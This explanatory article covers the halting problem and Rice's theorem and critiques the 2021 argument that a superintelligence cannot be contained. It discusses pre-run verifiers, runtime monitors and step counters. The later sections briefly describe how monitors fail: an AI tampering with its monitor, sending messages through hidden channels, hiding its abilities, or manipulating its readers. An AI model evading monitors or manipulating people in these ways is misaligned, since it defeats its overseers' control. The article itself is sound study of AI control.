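# Halting problem and Rice's theorem arguments that superintelligence cannot be contained

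## The halting problem, Rice's theorem and what "undecidable" means

Computability theory is the part of mathematical logic that studies what algorithms can and cannot do with unlimited time and memory. Its best-known result is that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this result to artificial intelligence in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the brightest humans, and "containing" it to mean blocking its program if running it would harm people and allowing it otherwise. They argued that no algorithm can do this, because an algorithm that could tell harmful programs from harmless ones would also solve the halting problem. How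 much follows from their argument depends on what the theory means by "algorithm" and by "undecidable", which has a narrower meaning in the theory than in ordinary use.

### Algorithms, machines and decision procedures

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a person or a machine can follow without any insight. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made this idea exact by simplifying what a clerk does with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite set. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal states. A finite table of rules determines, from the current state and the scanned symbol, what to write or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next.

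*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes the modern version, in which a machine halts when it reaches a state and symbol for which its table has no rule. The string under the head is then its output. If the machine never halts on an input, it has no output for that input. Each machine therefore computes a *partial function*, which may lack a value for some inputs.

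A rule table is a finite piece of text, so it can be encoded as a number. Turing's first example, a four-state machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, is encoded as a 47-digit number. With this encoding, one program can take another as input. Turing used it to design a *universal machine*, which takes the number of any machine T and an input I, and reproduces whatever T does on I. An everyday computer is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory. A system is *Turing-complete* if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Bédard's examples include Python, C and the video game Minecraft.

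The step from "no Turing machine can do it" to "no algorithm can do it" relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute everything a person could compute by a fixed procedure. The thesis isn't a theorem, and Turing admitted that any argument for it must appeal to intuition, but the rival definitions of computability proposed over ninety years have all picked out the same functions. Quantum computers can't compute any more functions, since, as Bédard points out, a Turing machine can simulate one, though exponentially more slowly. Faster hardware therefore doesn't remove the limits that follow.

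A *decision procedure* for a yes-or-no question is an algorithm that stops with the correct answer on every input the question covers. For example, "Is n a prime number?" has a decision procedure. A question is *undecidable* if no decision procedure for it exists.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, given the code of a program p and an input x, whether p halts on x. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the standard few-line proof that the problem is undecidable.

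1. Suppose that a decision procedure H exists: for every p and x, H stops and correctly outputs "halts" or "does not halt".
2. Write a new program q that uses H as a subroutine. Given the code of any program p, q first applies H to the question whether p halts on its own code. If H outputs "halts", q enters an endless loop. If H outputs "does not halt", q stops at once.
3. Run q on its own code. If H outputs "halts" for this case, q loops forever. If H outputs "does not halt", q stops. H is wrong either way, so H was not a decision procedure after all.

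In his 1936 paper, Turing proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will go on printing digits forever, or whether it will ever print a particular symbol such as 0. Textbooks usually credit the paper with proving the halting problem undecidable, but Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not occur in it and that Turing designed his machines to print digits without end. The familiar proof about stopping appears in a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

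The printing problem shows how the undecidability of one problem can be used to prove that another is undecidable. Any program can be altered so that, on a given input, it prints a special mark at the moment when it would have halted, and at no other time. The altered program prints the mark if and only if the original halts, so a procedure that could decide whether a program ever prints the mark could also decide whether a program halts. No procedure can decide halting, so the printing problem is undecidable too. Such an argument is a *reduction*, a proof that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is already known to be unsolvable. The 2021 proof about superintelligence is, in outline, the same argument with "harms humans" in place of "prints the mark".

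### Rice's theorem

One could hope that halting is an unlucky special case and that most questions about programs have decision procedures. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, ended that hope. Rice wrote about the sets of numbers that programs list. In the form now usual, which speaks of the functions that programs compute, the theorem puts two conditions on a property of programs:

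- The property is *semantic*: it depends only on what a program computes. If two programs halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs there, then both have the property or both lack it.
- The property is *non-trivial*: some programs have it and others lack it.

Every property that meets both conditions is undecidable.

The proof is again a reduction. Let L be a program that loops forever on every input, and suppose that L lacks the property. (If L has it, the same argument works for the opposite property, because swapping the answers of a decision procedure for one gives a decision procedure for the other.) Since the property is non-trivial, some program K has it. Now suppose we want to know whether a machine T halts on an input I. We can write a program Q that, on input n, first runs T on I. If that run finishes, Q ignores the result and does whatever K does on n.

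If T halts on I, then Q computes the same function as K after a delay, so it has the property. If T does not halt on I, then Q never gets past its first instruction, so it computes the same function as L, namely nothing, and lacks the property. Applying a decision procedure for the property to Q's code would therefore determine whether T halts on I. This doesn't require running Q, only writing its code, which is a mechanical task that always finishes whether or not T halts on I.

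Bédard's example is a harmless property, adding one to the input. Let K be a correct program for n + 1. Then Q computes n + 1 exactly when T halts on I, so no algorithm can sort all programs into those that add one and those that do not.

Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties, a condition that Alfonseca and colleagues omit when they state the theorem for "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine. Read literally, their statement is false. "Has at most 100 states" is a non-trivial property, and one can decide it by counting the states in the rule table. The property is not semantic, because adding a few hundred states that the machine never enters removes the property without changing the function the machine computes.

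| Property of a program | Semantic? | Non-trivial? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs n + 1 on every input n | yes | yes | no, by Rice's theorem |
| Halts on at least one input | yes | yes | no, by Rice's theorem |
| Computes a function that some Turing machine computes | yes | no | yes, the answer is always "yes" |
| Has at most 100 states | no | yes | yes, count them |
| Halts on input 0 within 1,000 steps | no | yes | yes, run it for 1,000 steps |
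| Prints the symbol 0 at some point when started on a blank tape | no | yes | no, by reduction from halting |

The last row shows that a question can be undecidable even when Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Whether a machine ever prints a 0 during its intermediate steps depends on how it computes as well as on what it computes, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The question is still undecidable, because the halting problem reduces to it directly.

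Undecidability also arises for programs that always halt, and Rice proved a second version of his theorem for functions that have a value for every input. A small construction makes this plausible. Given T and I, one can write a program that, on input n, runs T on I for n steps, then outputs 0 if T has halted by then and 1 if it has not. This program always halts, but it outputs 0 for some n if and only if T halts on I. So no procedure can decide, for every always-halting program, whether it ever outputs 0. One can still find the output for any single input by running the program.

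### What an undecidable problem leaves open

Under the halting theorem, for every procedure there is a program on which it fails. People often mistake this for the false claim that there is a program on which every procedure fails. In symbols, with H ranging over procedures that always stop and q over programs with their inputs, the theorem is ∀H ∃q (H is wrong about q), and the mistaken version is ∃q ∀H (H is wrong about q).

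The second is false. Any given program either halts on a given input or doesn't. Suppose one procedure always outputs "halts" and another always outputs "does not halt". Both procedures always stop, and one of them is right about this case. The same is true for any finite list of programs and inputs, because a procedure can contain a table of the right answers. Undecidability only appears when one procedure has to cover infinitely many cases.

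Even the program q in the proof is predictable to a person who knows what H outputs for q. It defeats H because its author built it around H. One can patch H by adding the right answer for q as a special case, but one can then build another program, q′, that defeats the patched procedure H′ in the same way, and so on without end. Rice acknowledged this limit on his own theorem: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Alfonseca and colleagues also note, in their definition of the halting problem, that undecidability does not make every program unpredictable.

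One of the stupid procedures is right, but the argument doesn't show which. If a program halts, we can confirm this by running it until it stops. If it is still running after a billion steps, it may be about to stop or it may never stop, and, as Bédard puts it, "no amount of waiting can confirm non-halting". Halting is therefore *semi-decidable*: an algorithm exists that outputs "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. Non-halting is not even semi-decidable. If an algorithm could confirm every case of non-halting, we could run it alongside the program itself and one of the two would always give the answer, so halting would be decidable.

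Some endless runs can be detected. Hamkins and Nenu observe that if a machine ever returns to exactly the same condition, with the same state, head position and tape contents, it must repeat itself forever, and an observer who keeps records will notice. On a computer with a fixed amount of memory, every endless run eventually repeats because there are only finitely many possible conditions, so the theorem depends on the tape being unlimited. The hard cases are runs that go on forever without repeating. For example, a program might search for ever larger twin primes (primes that differ by two). If there is a largest pair, the program will go on checking larger numbers forever after finding it. To know that the search will never succeed again, one needs a proof that no larger pair exists.

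### From halting to Gödel's theorem

So the natural way to show that a program never halts is by mathematical proof, but the undecidability of halting also limits what can be proved. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for whole-number arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as long as an algorithm can check its proofs. Bédard derives a version of this *incompleteness* theorem from the halting problem.

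Suppose a set of axioms is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, and that an algorithm can check its proofs. If the axioms proved every true statement of the form "T never halts on I", an algorithm could decide halting. It would run T on I one step at a time and, after each step, check the next text in a list of all possible texts, ordered by length, for a valid proof that T never halts on I. If T halts, the run will show it. If T never halts, the search will eventually find the proof. Because the axioms are sound, the search cannot find such a proof when T does halt. But no algorithm can decide halting, so for some T and I, T never halts on I and the axioms do not prove it.

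The gap consists only of programs that never halt, at least when the axioms are strong enough to describe a computation step by step. If a program halts, its run is finite, and Hamkins and Nenu describe how to write out the whole run as a proof in ordinary arithmetic. *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (2019) has an even shorter derivation of incompleteness. If the axioms proved or refuted every statement, searching through the proofs would be enough to solve the halting problem.

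Both derivations rely on soundness, a strong assumption. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) sketches a refinement by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that needs only consistency, meaning that the axioms never prove both a statement and its negation. It replaces the halting problem with an easier task. Given a machine that may accept, reject or run forever, a guesser must always stop, and must output "accept" if the machine accepts and "reject" if it rejects. If the machine runs forever, either output will do. Even this is impossible, because a program can run the guesser on its own code and do the opposite of what the guesser outputs. But if consistent axioms settled every statement, a guesser could succeed by searching for a proof that the machine rejects or a proof that it does not, and answering accordingly.

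The order of the quantifiers matters here as well. Every sound set of axioms leaves some true statement about halting unproved, but no such statement is unprovable from all sound sets. Adding the unproved statement as an axiom gives a larger set that is still sound and proves the statement in one line. But some other program never halts, and the larger set can't prove that it doesn't.

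## The 2021 proof that containing a superintelligence is incomputable

Computer scientists applied the halting argument to dangerous software decades before anyone applied it to superintelligence. In the 1980s Fred Cohen, then a doctoral student, studied computer viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs by inserting a possibly modified copy of themselves. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) proved that no procedure can tell exactly which programs are viruses. Suppose a procedure D could. Cohen described a program that applies D to its own code and infects other programs only if D outputs "not a virus". If D outputs "virus", the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D outputs "not a virus", the program infects others, so it is one. D is wrong either way, just as H was wrong about q in the proof for halting.

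Even so, Cohen pointed out that "any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme". His sample virus marks each infected file with the first line 1234567, so a computer that refuses to run files with that first line is protected against it. An attacker who knows the rule can change the line to 123456, and the defender then needs a new rule. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy then known, because a virus can't spread between systems that share nothing, even if nobody can detect it. He thought isolation was too restrictive for people who want to benefit from each other's work. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, wrote that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that one has to redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

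Alfonseca and colleagues posted their paper on superintelligence as a preprint in July 2016, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in January 2021. News outlets reported it widely, often as a mathematical proof that people could never control a superintelligent machine. The proof is the same in both versions, but the surrounding text differs. The journal abstract describes "total containment" as impossible, while the preprint has only "such containment". The journal version also adds a scenario in which a perfectly secure box already holds the machine, and experts test it there to decide whether to let it out. The machine is already contained in the everyday sense, and the open question is whether anyone can safely release it.

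### The proof step by step

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as a programmable machine whose program R can simulate a universal Turing machine. R receives an input D, which represents the state of the world, and the machine acts on the world according to the output R(D). The machine is *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there are grounds to expect R(D) to hurt people, and lets it act otherwise.

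They split this containment problem into two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans, and FALSE if it will not. Computing this function is the *harming problem*.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D). It blocks the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" adds that Harm would have to simulate R(D) in isolation, because a safety test must not hurt anyone. This doesn't follow, because a checker can tell that a program is harmless by reading its code and finding no instruction that affects the outside world. The proof doesn't depend on the claim about simulation, though.

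The proof depends on a third program, HaltHarm(T, I), which takes the code of a Turing machine T and an input I. HaltHarm first runs T on I and, if that run finishes, calls HarmHumans(), which stands for any explicit program that harms people and finishes in finite time. Running T can't hurt anyone, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. So HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T halts on I.

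Theorem 1 is that the harming problem is undecidable. The proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose that an algorithm computes Harm(R, D) for every program R and every input D.
2. Then it also works when R is HaltHarm and D is the pair (T, I).
3. In that case it returns TRUE if and only if HaltHarm harms humans on (T, I), which happens if and only if T halts on I.
4. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. No algorithm can do that, so no algorithm computes Harm.

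This proof is correct, and all it assumes about harm is that some harmful action takes a finite time and some endless computation harms nobody. With HelpHumans() in place of HarmHumans(), the same four steps prove that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will help anyone. The proof doesn't depend on the program being intelligent either, and Alfonseca and colleagues accept that the limit also applies to ordinary software. They write that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, and that people use their phones every day without worrying about it. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they concede that computability theory can't settle that question.

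Assumption 2 introduces superintelligence. It states that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every input such a machine can run, and that the language of R contains at least one operation HarmHumans(). Corollary 3 states that the containment problem is incomputable, which the authors explain as meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

### Whether we could recognise a superintelligence

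Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They treat "display superintelligence" as a non-trivial property of programs and conclude that it is undecidable. But their statement of the theorem omits the word "semantic", and the theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes. A program that answers very hard questions within seconds computes the same function as one that gives the same answers after idling for a million years, yet few people would call the second one superintelligent. If speed counts, superintelligence is not a semantic property and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it.

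If one defines superintelligence by a program's answers alone, Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides, for every possible program, whether it is superintelligent. Recognising one existing superintelligent machine is a much smaller task, which people can do by giving it problems and looking at its solutions. A machine that hid its abilities might fool them, but that danger has nothing to do with Rice's theorem.

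"Harm humans" isn't clearly a semantic property either, since two programs with the same final output may operate different machinery before they finish. Theorem 1 avoids this difficulty because it reduces the halting problem directly to the problem of deciding whether a program harms humans.

### From Theorem 1 to Corollary 3

Control, as defined, calls Harm, which Theorem 1 shows can't be computed. This rules out one way of computing Control. Ruling out every other way requires the opposite reduction, from harm to control, which is easy for a controller that decides before the run begins. Suppose such a controller always stops and either blocks or allows R on D. Then Harm(R, D) is TRUE if it blocks the run and FALSE if it allows the run. This controller would solve the harming problem, so it can't exist.

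The reduction fails for a controller that lets R start and may step in later. Such a controller hasn't yet classified the run as harmless when it lets R start, so its decision doesn't show whether R is harmful. Corollary 3 therefore applies only to controllers that decide whether a program is harmless before letting it run.

Alfonseca and colleagues are right that holding R fixed doesn't by itself make its behaviour decidable, if R accepts arbitrary instructions from the world. One could object that Theorem 1 concerns all programs, whereas a superintelligence would be one program, but HaltHarm is also one program. Only its input varies, and no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will do harm. The same is true of any fixed program that can interpret arbitrary code and take a harmful action depending on the result. For example, an assistant program might run a chemical plant and obey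 every instruction of the form "run this code, and when it finishes, open the valve". Anyone who could predict, for every such instruction, whether the valve will open could solve the halting problem.

Their Assumption 2, however, doesn't imply that R behaves like this assistant. It lets R simulate any Turing machine and includes HarmHumans() in the language in which R is written. A program S in that language could read a pair (T, I), run T on I, erase the result and output the word "done". S satisfies the assumption. It can simulate HaltHarm, but the simulated call to HarmHumans() only changes symbols in S's memory. The correct value of Harm(S, D) is FALSE for every D, so for S the harming problem is decidable and containment is trivial. S is not a superintelligence, but the corollary assumes nothing about intelligence beyond universality.

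A machine can simulate a harmful program without having the equipment to do harm. Theorem 1 relies on this distinction, because its proof counts the run of T as harmless whatever T is simulating. To support its assumption, the paper quotes Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. Such a person could work through the code of a missile-launching program by hand without launching a missile.

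Harm is undecidable for the whole class of programs that satisfy Assumption 2, because HaltHarm belongs to the class. It doesn't follow that harm is undecidable for each member. That conclusion requires the further premise that R passes the results of arbitrary computations on to something that can hurt people. Whether a real machine would do so depends on what its builders connect it to and how it tends to behave.

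### Refusing when unsure

The definition of "containable" requires a controller to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. Without the second requirement, containment would be easy to compute, since an algorithm that blocks everything never lets harm through.

A less drastic blocker could search for a proof that R is harmless on D, allow the run if it finds one within an hour, and refuse otherwise. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies an unsafe system and *complete* if it never rejects a safe one. Theorem 1 rules out a verifier that always stops and is both sound and complete, but not one that always stops and is only sound. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), give a simple example with halting in place of harm. To make sure every accepted program eventually stops, a verifier can accept only programs that stop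 within 100 steps. It wrongly rejects a program that stops at step 101, but it never accepts one that runs forever.

Every sound blocker that always stops must block infinitely many harmless runs. If it blocked only finitely many, adding them as a list of exceptions would turn it into a decision procedure for harm. But the theorem doesn't determine how valuable the blocked runs would have been. In the harmless runs of HaltHarm, T computes forever without contact with the world, so blocking them all loses nothing. One can construct cases where blocking does lose something, such as a program that does useful work while it runs T in the background, and harms people if T ever halts. The sensible response is to ask for the same program without the harmful step.

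Sealing a superintelligence in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, would mean forgoing its enormous potential benefits, as Alfonseca and colleagues point out. Many checks are possible between the sealed cage and unlimited access, and the proof does not show how much useful work could pass them.

The journal version contains a concession that the preprint lacks. After citing research on approximate solutions to the halting problem, Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case we must accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding if a machine is harmful. This combines two kinds of error, passing a harmful run and refusing a harmless one. Theorem 1 guarantees only that a checker that always stops will make some error, not which kind. A checker that refuses whenever it is unsure errs only by refusing harmless runs. Their conclusion that there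 are mathematical limits on using one AI to "guarantee a null catastrophic risk" from another therefore goes further than their theorem. An error rate also presupposes a probability distribution over programs and inputs, which they don't specify.

### Stopping the harmful step

HaltHarm does nothing harmful until its last call, so a monitor could run alongside it and stop it only when it tries to call HarmHumans(). If T halts, the monitor blocks the call, and if T never halts, the harmless run continues. For the programs that make Harm undecidable, this monitor prevents all harm without blocking any harmless run or having to predict whether T will halt.

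This doesn't contradict Theorem 1. An algorithm that computes Harm must output FALSE after a finite time whenever a run is harmless, and the monitor never outputs FALSE. Halting is semi-decidable, and a monitor only needs to confirm the positive case, which an observer can do by watching the program run.

The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the theory of such monitors in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). They watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections belong to this class. By definition, these monitors have too little information to predict what the program will do later. One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs just two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first and switches to the second when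 the program reads a file. From then on, it terminates the program if it tries to send a message. This works however complicated the program is, because the monitor never analyses it.

Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can only enforce *safety properties*, rules that no "bad thing" happens during a run. A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "Never call HarmHumans()" is a safety property, but "Every customer who pays eventually receives the service" is not, because at any moment the service could still arrive later.

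Hamlen and colleagues made the connection with the halting problem explicit. They considered the rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program will obey this rule is as hard as the halting problem. A monitor can still enforce the rule by intervening when the program is about to make a forbidden write. The disadvantage is that the violation may come late in a run, and someone may have to undo a half-finished job, whereas a check in advance finds the problem before the program runs.

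Laboratories in 2026 likewise contain their models by restricting access and halting jobs, without computing anything like Harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxed environments for models during research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Monitors can fail for reasons unrelated to undecidability. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a mechanism that lacks the computing power to prevent a violation from one that can't observe the relevant events. In the second case, no mechanism with the same view of the program will succeed, however much computing power it has. This can happen with the rule about sending messages because, as Schneider warned, there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the definition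 of "send" must include them all. The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor, and the monitor must be able to stop what it sees. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, later built this last condition into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

The hardest cases for a monitor are harms with no recognisable event before them. Most harmful actions aren't labelled the way HarmHumans() is. Cohen met this problem with computer viruses. Under his definition, a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run) counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, and it uses the same system services as any legitimate program. He concluded that exact detection by behaviour is undecidable too.

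Persuasion is the clearest example for superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as evidence that even a machine that only answers questions could manipulate its users. A monitor can check the message on the screen, but the harm comes later, through what the reader does. The monitor could block every message, or allow only yes-or-no answers, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has proposed. To block only the harmful messages, it would have to predict their effects on people, which again requires computing Harm.

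Even here, the main obstacle is the difficulty of predicting people, not the halting problem. There are finitely many messages of, say, a thousand characters or fewer, so in any one situation a finite table could list the right verdict for each. Nobody can predict people well enough to write that table.

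## Proving particular and restricted systems safe

Theorem 1 rules out a procedure that sorts all programs into harmful and harmless ones, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is harmless before running it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made this their main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published a month after the journal version of the paper. They accepted the proof, but pointed out that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. They wrote that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and engineers have proved that an entire operating system does what it should.

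A co-author of the response added in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source* that this kind of reasoning "proves too much", since it would imply that nobody can show anything about any program. That is a fair criticism of the argument as newspapers reported it. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that some programs are predictable, so they need a further reason why a superintelligence wouldn't be one of them.

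Even Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that people can't fully control advanced AI, accepts that some programs can be verified. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the example of a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which existing tools can verify from its source code. Yampolskiy prefers to argue from the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case would also cover the easier ones. But failing to solve the worst case doesn't show that the easier ones are unsolvable, and the builders of an AI have some choice about which case they face. He expects that they will eventually have to face the hardest case as technology progresses.

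### Turing-complete programs with the world as input

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection. They call formal verification a fruitful field with safety-critical uses such as train scheduling, but say it is "only available to highly restricted classes of programs and inputs". They think a superintelligence would fall outside those classes because its builders would write it in a Turing-complete language, equip it with powerful sensors and give it the state of the world as input. It would need all this, they say, to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

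A program written in a Turing-complete language, such as C or Python, can still be predictable, as CSER's harmless one-line program would be. A proof can also cover infinitely many inputs. One can prove that a sorting program works on every list, just as the proof of Pythagoras' theorem covers every right triangle.

A proof needs an exact specification. Proving that a machine will never harm people would therefore require a mathematical description of people and of everything that can hurt them, and nobody has one. Engineers can prove narrower properties, such as that a control program never opens a valve while its pressure sensor reads above a certain value.

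CSER's researchers also suggested that engineers could design an AI not to execute arbitrary subroutines, arguing that it could solve the problems people care about without doing so. A person with pencil and paper could work through any program, but people choose which programs to work through for a reason.

This suggestion has become much less convincing. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, already cited a classification of AI agents in which the most autonomous ones create and execute their own code, and by 2026 agents routinely write and run code. Most of that code has a sensible purpose and soon finishes, as CSER's researchers would expect, but this isn't guaranteed, and a user or an attacker can ask an agent to run something else.

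An operating system is a better model for agents that can run any code than a one-line program is. It runs whatever programs its users install, but engineers can still prove things about it because the proofs concern what the system lets those programs do. Similarly, one could let an agent run any code and verify the enclosure in which the code runs. Such a proof can rule out only the harms that one can specify, such as access to a given file or network.

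### Parts that always halt

Melo and colleagues at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica propose a stricter design. Since no procedure can check an arbitrary AI after the fact, they want to build AI from parts with proven properties, joined by operations that preserve those properties. They start with halting. An ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions on each input. Each operation takes finite time, so each layer does too, and so does a stack of finitely many layers.

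Some programming languages already enforce halting. Coq, for example, accepts a program only if its checker can establish that the program halts, as a commenter in the forum thread on Rice's theorem notes. Every language of this kind leaves out some programs that always halt, though programmers seldom need the functions they compute. If we number the accepted programs that turn whole numbers into whole numbers, we can define d(n) as one more than the output of program n on input n. A program that always halts can compute d, because all the accepted programs halt. But d differs from each program n on input n, so the language can't express d.

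Halting alone doesn't make an AI safe, so Melo and colleagues add a *judge function*, an algorithm that takes an input and the AI's output and returns TRUE if the output is acceptable. If every input is exactly L bits long, whether the network ever misbehaves is decidable, because one can run it on all 2^L possible inputs and apply the judge to each output. For L = 10 this takes 1,024 runs. For L = 300, which is enough for about 37 characters of plain text, it takes about 2 × 10^90 runs, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many for anyone to finish.

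Their more practical proposal is to run the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a dummy output that the judge approves. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, and nobody has to check the inputs in advance. One of their examples is a network that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. The raw number may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which makes no sense for a probability, so a last step clips it to that range.

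Clipping works because "between 0 and 1" has an exact definition. A judge for "harmless to people" would have to do what Harm does, and Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. The closest existing systems they know of are Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block harmful outputs of language models. These learn from examples what to block, so they come without a proof.

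### Loops and step counters

A language model generates text in a loop, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and stops when it generates an end marker. Each token takes a fixed amount of computation, but the model may never generate the marker, so developers cut the text off after a set number of tokens. Some methods for improving a model's reasoning deliberately lengthen this loop by preventing the model from stopping and appending the word "Wait". An agent adds a second loop, in which a program repeatedly calls the model and feeds the results of its actions back to it. That loop may never end either, in which case the judge never receives a final output.

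Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps, whatever the model outputs. They also suggest giving the AI a utility function with a penalty that grows over time until no reward is worth continuing for. They write that this guarantees halting, but it doesn't, because the penalty affects only a system that really pursues the utility function its designers wrote, and they prove that whether an arbitrary AI does so is undecidable. The counter works regardless of what the model pursues because it is outside the model.

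An agent acts on the world while it runs, so a judge that waits for the final output may also come too late. A judge that intercepts each action, as Schneider's monitors do, avoids this problem and works even if the agent's loop never ends.

Melo and colleagues make the stronger claim that guaranteeing halting also makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true if inputs have at most L bits, because one can check them all, but false if inputs can have any length. A counterexample is the program that, on input n, runs a Turing machine T for n steps and outputs "bad" if T has halted. The program always halts, but deciding for every T whether it ever outputs "bad" would solve the halting problem.

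A step counter makes the claim true if its limit is the same for every input. A program that stops within N steps can read at most N symbols of its input. Later symbols can't affect the result, so there are only finitely many cases to check. The program in the counterexample has no such limit, because it runs longer for larger n. Without a fixed limit on running time, a guarantee that the program halts isn't enough for decidability.

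The number of cases still grows exponentially with N. One megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number to about 2^80, or 10^24. In practice, engineers verify large programs without checking every case. For a program with a loop, they look for a condition that holds at the start, that every pass through the loop preserves, and that rules out the bad event. If they find one, the bad event never happens, even if the loop runs forever.

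### The busy beaver

This method has since succeeded on an example that Alfonseca and colleagues chose to show how hard containment would be in practice: preventing a program from being a *busy beaver*. A busy beaver is an n-state Turing machine that starts from a blank tape and halts after leaving at least as many non-blank symbols as any other n-state machine that halts. In 2021 nobody could prevent this even for machines with five states and two symbols. The best machine known, which dated from 1989, leaves 4,098 symbols and halts after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it, and any of them might have eventually halted with more symbols on its tape. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that checking a superintelligence for harm would be even harder.

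In 1990 Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove the 1989 machine to be the winner. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). Most members of their online collaboration have no academic post. A contributor known as mxdys released the complete proof in spring 2024, written in Coq so that a computer could check every step.

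There are about 16.7 trillion possible rule tables for five-state machines, but the proof considers only 181,385,789 machines. It starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it reaches a missing rule, and tries every way of filling that rule in. This skips tables that differ only in rules the machine never uses, or only in the names of the states.

Each of these machines then goes through a series of *deciders*, algorithms that output "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". No decider can work for every Turing machine, so the collaborators wrote several, each for a large family of machines. The machines that halt were easy to identify, because none takes more than 47,176,870 steps and a computer can run them to the end.

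Almost all the deciders for machines that never halt use one idea. A *configuration* is a machine's state, head position and tape contents at one moment. The decider looks for a set of configurations that contains the starting one but no halting ones, and that no step leads out of. If it finds such a set, the machine stays in it and runs forever. For example, suppose a machine that reads a blank in state A leaves it unchanged, moves right and stays in state A. The set is all configurations with a blank tape and state A. The machine starts in one of them, and every step leads to another.

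The set may contain configurations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much simpler to describe than the actual run. If the decider finds no suitable set, it outputs "unknown". The deciders are therefore sound but incomplete, like a blocker that refuses any program it cannot prove safe. Engineers use the same method to prove that an endless loop stays safe, with dangerous configurations in place of halting ones.

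The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically at first and starts repeating a pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. The full proof takes about 45 minutes to run on 13 processor cores, and a reader who trusts Coq needs to inspect only a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions.

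In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's model Claude to translate the proof, except for two machines, into Lean, another language for computer-checked proofs. *TMBR* (2026), the collaboration's monthly report on BusyBeaverWiki, records that contributors had added those two by 25 July. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so nobody had to predict what code Claude would write. Lean is a judge function in the sense of Melo and colleagues, for a task where an exact judge exists.

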